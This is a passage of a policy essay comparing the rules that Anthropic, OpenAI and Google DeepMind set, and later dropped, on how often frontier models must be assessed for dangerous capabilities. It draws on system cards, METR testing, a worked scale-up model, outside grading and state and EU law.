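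This mattered less than it might have because Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 had needed only ASL-2, so Anthropic was strengthening its protections without a comprehensive assessment. It still had to rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4, and relied on the automated tests to show that the model was well below the thresholds.

Anthropic's wording makes its cards an unreliable guide to what the policy required. The summary of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card refers to tests "mandated by our Responsible Scaling Policy", although a few pages later Anthropic explains that the policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That model came out just over six months after Claude Opus 4, so the time condition may well have applied, but the word "mandated" doesn't prove it.

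### OpenAI's tests during training

The best evidence of how OpenAI tested its models while its twofold interval was in force is its *o1 System Card* (2024), published on 12 September for its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI wrote that it "performed evaluations throughout model training and development", with a final round before launch. This is consistent with testing at every doubling of effective compute, but OpenAI did not link the tests to doublings or say how many it had run.

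OpenAI also did not cite its other trigger, a major algorithmic breakthrough, when it described the timing. It rated both models medium risk overall because of persuasion and biological threats, and that rating allowed it to release them.

The results show that a model can change quickly just before launch. A near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7 percent of high-school hacking challenges and 2.5 percent of professional ones, while the final version solved 43 percent and 7.3 percent. Effective compute in pretraining could hardly have doubled between the two versions, so testing only at each doubling would have missed the difference. OpenAI did catch it. The rating did not depend on the weaker version, because another version without the final safety training had already performed about as well as the finished model.

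Outside testers had little time. METR had two weeks with an early version of o1-preview (received on 26 August), 12 days with o1-mini (28 August) and six days with a later o1-preview (3 September) before it stopped testing on 9 September. It could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do, partly because a small amount of work on the agent software had improved their performance substantially, and more work might have improved it further.

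In April 2025, METR had access to earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini for 15 days. According to OpenAI's system card, these were the first models released under version 2 of its framework, which OpenAI had published the day before their release. Most of the testing must therefore have happened while the twofold interval still applied. OpenAI judged the results under the new rules and found neither model reached the High threshold.

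METR did not think that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it found that the model's ability to work alone had grown faster than expected from earlier trends. It also warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances from testing a fully trained model, and suggested testing during development. OpenAI included this advice in its card while it was dropping its commitment to test at every doubling during training.

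The twofold interval also covered only models that met OpenAI's definition of a frontier model, so it did not require a test when other models improved. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April, the day before it replaced the interval, saying that the model was not a frontier model.

### Google DeepMind's short window

Google DeepMind's sixfold interval could have affected only Gemini 2.0 and the later versions of Gemini 1.5. Gemini 1.5 first appeared in February 2024, three months before the company published the interval. By the time Gemini 2.5 appeared in March 2025, the framework promised only "regular" tests.

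Google DeepMind applied its framework to Gemini 2.0 but didn't say whether a sixfold increase in effective compute had prompted a test. If the company was already applying its three-month condition for fine-tuning during the pilot, the first test under that condition should have been due in August 2024.

An upgrade to Gemini 1.5 Pro that September was the kind of change this condition was meant to cover. In Anthropic's published comparisons with its own models, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 67.7 percent for the May version to 86.5 percent for the September version. A gain that large within four months was a good reason to assess the model for dangerous capabilities, although mathematics is not itself one of them.

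## The clauses compared

The table below covers every version of the three frameworks. Versions with the same clause share a row. The last column gives the company's reason for changing the timing of its tests.

| Version | Compute step | Time clause | Models and stages covered | Strength of the promise | Buffer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | 4× | 3 months | All models, including mid-training | "Will" | 6× | First version |
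| Anthropic 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 (2024–25) | 4× | 6 months | New and existing models | "Will routinely" | Informal forecasts | Rushed testing; immature science |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | None | A report every 3–6 months | Public models and riskier internal ones | "Will publish" | None | None specific to the interval |
| OpenAI beta (2023) | 2× | None | Frontier models before, during and after training | Firm, "as often as needed" | Forecasts, no figure | First version |
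| OpenAI version 2 (2025) | None | None | Models due for deployment; some checkpoints | Firm, but staff judge doubtful cases | None | Gains without major new training runs |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (2024) | 6× | 3 months of "fine-tuning progress" | "Our models" | "Aiming" | 6× or 3 months | First version |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (Feb. 2025) | None | "Regularly" | Most powerful frontier models | Intention | No figure | None |
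| Google DeepMind 3.0 (Sept. 2025) | None | None | First external release; later versions with a material gain | States that it does test | No figure | A material change may alter the risk |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | None | None | As in 3.0, if the gain could also undermine the case for accepting the risks | States that it does test | "Marginally earlier" | None for the narrower trigger |

For only 263 days, between Google DeepMind's first version and its second, all three frameworks specified how much compute could grow before a model should be assessed again. OpenAI's framework did so for almost 16 months and Anthropic's for 29. None of the three has done so since 24 February 2026.

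The companies seldom combined numbers with firm wording. Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to test when it gave a figure, and after it dropped the figure it began to write that it does test. OpenAI made a firm promise about compute but set no time limit. Only Anthropic's first two clauses combine "will", a factor and a time limit, and the word "routinely" weakens the second.

### One scale-up under each clause

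Suppose that a developer raises the effective compute of its models a hundredfold. A step of *k* fits into that increase

log 100 / log *k*

times, which is 6.6 for a twofold step, 3.3 for a fourfold one and 2.6 for a sixfold one. Only a full step calls for an assessment, so the developer has to carry out six, three or two. The twofold and fourfold steps both end at 64 times the starting point and leave the last 1.6-fold growth untested. The sixfold steps end at 36 times and leave a factor of 2.8.

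Converting steps to months requires a growth rate. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold a year in its worked example. This rate is illustrative rather than measured, but it lies between the eightfold and nearly twelvefold rates implied by the company's other statements. At ninefold a year, a *k*-fold step takes 12 × log *k* / log 9 months, and the whole hundredfold increase takes about 25 months.

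In the last column of the next table, the same increase happens in one 100-day training run. The developer uses compute at a constant rate and has just assessed its previous model, so on day 30 the new model has 30 times the effective compute of the old one.

| Clause | Full steps in a hundredfold increase | Months per step | Assessments in 25 months of steady growth | Assessment days in one 100-day run |
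|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta: 2× | 6 | 3.8 | 6 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| Anthropic 1.0: 4× or 3 months | 3 | 7.6 | 8 | 4, 16, 64 |
| Anthropic 2.0: 4× or 6 months | 3 | 7.6 | 4 | 4, 16, 64 |
| Google DeepMind 1.0: 6× or 3 months | 2 | 9.8 | 8 | 6, 36 |

The table reads Google DeepMind's three months as calendar months, and assumes that both its clause and Anthropic's second one applied to unfinished models.

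Under steady growth, the time limit triggers every assessment for the companies that set one. Effective compute grows only 1.7-fold in three months, and growth is measured afresh after each assessment, so a developer that tests every three months never reaches a fourfold or sixfold increase. Google DeepMind, with the largest factor, would have had to test eight times, and OpenAI, with the smallest, six times. People usually compare the clauses by their factors alone, which wrongly suggests that OpenAI would have had to test more often.

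A fourfold step in effective compute comes before a three-month time limit only if compute grows more than 256-fold a year (4⁴), and a sixfold step only if it grows more than 1,296-fold (6⁴). When Anthropic doubled its time limit to six months in 2024, the rate needed for the fourfold step fell to sixteenfold (4²), not far above the nearly twelvefold rate that its own figures implied. The fourfold step was therefore almost redundant outside large training runs in 2023, and the longer time limit made it matter more.

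In the single run, the order is as expected from the factors, and the time clauses never apply. If a three-month limit were the only clause, the developer would test on about day 91, when the model would have 91 times the effective compute of its predecessor.

But the compute steps come close together at the start of such a run. OpenAI's clause requires four assessments in the first 16 days and none in the last 36. If a full assessment takes a month, as Anthropic intended in 2024, the results of the day 4 test arrive on day 34, when the model's compute has grown more than eightfold since the test. A developer could keep to a twofold or fourfold step in this run only by pausing or by using automated tests for the early steps. The sixfold step requires no test in the last 64 days, during which the model's compute grows 2.8-fold.

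Growth that averages ninefold a year may come from one big training run followed by months of fine-tuning and better tools, during which pretraining compute doesn't grow. Requiring an assessment after a set increase in compute suits the run, while a time limit is better suited to the months after it, which is a good argument for having both.

### When pretraining speeds up

OpenAI's recent figures show how far a developer can depart from a steady rate. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

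If tests were triggered by a compute step based on loss, this would make them more frequent immediately. Assuming the old slope corresponded to ninefold growth a year and the curve linking loss to compute had kept its shape, a twofold step would now require a test about every 16 days, a fourfold step every 32 and a sixfold step every 42. A three-month limit would not change, so effective compute would grow nearly fiftyfold between tests, up from 1.7-fold. Release-based rules, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use, would require more tests only if the companies released models more often or judged more of their updates to be significant.

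These figures are too extreme to take literally, since they imply growth of several millionfold a year. They fit a sudden jump better than a lasting rate, and gw (2026) suggests a cause for such a jump in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. OpenAI could then scale up quickly with computing power it already had. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the leading explanation.

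That dispute matters much more for forecasts, and so for the width of a safety buffer, than for the timing of the next test. OpenAI's models grew by several steps in a few months, whether OpenAI was catching up or had found a permanently faster way to improve, and a developer should want to test them along the way. OpenAI had dropped its twofold step ten months before the break in the trend. Anthropic dropped its fourfold step in the same month as the break, though its models may not have followed OpenAI's curve.

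Loss is a poor measure of some other gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Under a step based on loss, o3 would not have needed a new assessment. Such gains were common. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models.

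Loss can also fall quickly without an equally sharp change in broader measures. METR has since noted that two capability indices do not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A step measured in index points would therefore have been reached about as often as before, while one measured in loss would have been reached far more often. METR's tentative explanation for the difference is that models vary in how well they use additional output.

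When an assessment trigger relies on loss, a more dangerous model can go untested if loss understates its progress, as it did with o3, whereas overstating progress only leads to some unnecessary tests. A developer could limit the risk of a missed assessment by keeping a step based on loss and adding a time limit or a rule for large gains on benchmarks.

A post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls loss a much better guide than a plain count of training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss is also becoming easier to check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, published in reply to OpenAI's, so outsiders now have data from two of the three companies that they lacked when the companies wrote their interval clauses.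 To check a fourfold step, they would still need the curve that converts each company's loss into compute.

### What the companies' reasons count against

All three companies ended up without a fixed interval for tests, although most of their reasons for changing the clauses were objections to the particular number or to compute as the unit, rather than to having any fixed number.

Anthropic's complaint about rushed testing is a reason not to set the limit at three months, and Anthropic was right to lengthen it to six in 2024 while keeping the fourfold step. The changelog in its current policy contains no similar complaint about six months, so rushed testing does not explain why Anthropic removed the limit in 2026.

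The immaturity of the science counts against a precise buffer. It also weakens the case for any particular step, because a developer that can't tell how far a model is from a capability threshold can't show that a factor of two, four or six is small enough. But a developer that doesn't know the distance should be cautious and either test more often or set its alarm earlier, and dropping the number doesn't accomplish either of these.

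Anthropic also argued in 2024 that specific methods may become outdated as research moves on. A rule such as spending 1 percent of a model's training cost on elicitation could become outdated, as could a fourfold step. The remedy is to revise the figure. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, so it is unlikely to have found revision too difficult.

OpenAI's point that models can improve without major new training runs is the best of the reasons, and it counts against using compute to decide when to test. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 supports it, and so does the jump in hacking scores shortly before the launch of o1-preview. The point favors setting a maximum number of months between tests, testing after a set improvement on dangerous tasks, or testing before every release. OpenAI chose the last of these, but its point doesn't count against testing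 on a fixed schedule during long training runs.

Google DeepMind gave no reason for dropping the sixfold step. A maximum interval protects against changes that nobody has noticed, so Google DeepMind's later point about material changes in capability isn't an argument against one. The argument about competitors, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic both made, doesn't apply to any kind of testing interval, because it concerns promises that would put a company at a disadvantage, such as pausing alone.

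Kaplan's recent objections to loss concern a different use of it, in the shared limits on development that OpenAI has proposed. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic replied that, among other problems, developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

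Both problems are smaller for an assessment interval. A developer that reaches a step has to test its model but doesn't have to stop, so it has less to gain by moving its effort to reinforcement learning. If it did so anyway, a time limit would still require a test.

Together, the good reasons support a different clause from the original ones. It would have a time limit longer than three months, a trigger for gains on relevant tasks whatever their source, and a schedule of automated tests for long training runs. The companies had most of these features at one time or another, but no company had all of them at once.

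### How outside graders scored the clauses

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria, including "Evaluation Frequency". For full marks, a company has to repeat its tests regularly, with the strongest elicitation it can manage, to account for new post-training enhancements and testing techniques. It should set the frequency by both time and growth in effective compute, and clearly justify its choice.

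Anthropic scored 100 percent, Google DeepMind 10 and OpenAI 0. Among the other nine companies, the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90, Microsoft 75, and G42 and Magic 50 each, while Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Cohere scored 0.

Anthropic's score is for the clause it dropped in February 2026. Its current policy would presumably score much lower on this criterion, because it sets a deadline for publishing a report but not for repeating tests. Full marks were generous even for the old clause, since the criterion requires clear reasoning and Anthropic never explained the factor of four. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present and not how good it is, which may be why the weakness of "routinely" did not lower Anthropic's score.

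Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, which are almost the same figures as in Google DeepMind's version 1.0. Google DeepMind might have scored about as well as Naver if it had kept that first clause, even though the clause only said it was "aiming" to test. It scored 10 percent for version 3.0, despite that version's firmer wording.

The overall grades barely reflect testing frequency, which is worth 1.25 percent of the total once the weights at each level of the study are multiplied. Anthropic scored 34 percent overall and would still have about 33 percent, the same as OpenAI, if it lost every mark on this criterion. Someone who read only the totals would hardly notice that a company had dropped its testing interval.

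Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. For example, Google DeepMind first said that it "will" update its safety cases, then that it "may" do so if necessary. They argue that without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. This criticism applies to the twofold and sixfold steps, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind removed without saying so. Stelling and colleagues praise Anthropic for explaining its 2026 rewrite at length, though little of that explanation concerned the assessment interval.

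The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets the companies' clauses side by side without scoring them. Of the timing clauses it quotes, only Anthropic's, Naver's and Microsoft's contain a fixed interval in months. Since Anthropic's rewrite, only Naver's and Microsoft's still do.

Microsoft's clause comes closest to meeting the objections to the early clauses. The company runs a quick check, called a leading indicator assessment, during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. It repeats the check at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment. The first stage is the weak point because a single check at any time "during" pretraining would satisfy the rule, however long the run.

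Two other companies quoted by METR rely on benchmark scores instead of a compute step or a calendar. Magic, which develops coding models, planned to start a full program of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored more than 50 percent on a public coding benchmark. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that a model is below a danger threshold if it does worse on relevant benchmarks than another developer's model that tests have definitely shown to be below it. G42's rule saves a lot of work for a company behind the leaders, but it can't help Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind when their newest model is the strongest one available, because there is no stronger tested model to compare it with.

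### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to an interval clause. As quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it requires signatories to run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. If a company uses compute, it chooses the size of the step. Signatories must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting its risks no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, and the code ties a full assessment to that update. The exceptions in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework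 apply to this update.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it has given the office in writing. The quoted provision doesn't say how often to carry out these assessments. The law also penalizes a company for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues put the penalty at up to $1 million per violation and add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A broken promise to test at every fourfold step would be easier to prove than a broken promise to test "regularly", so the law gives companies a reason to avoid exact figures. New York's RAISE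 Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November 2026 report by The Paypers, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Those deadlines don't determine when a company has to test a model that is still growing.
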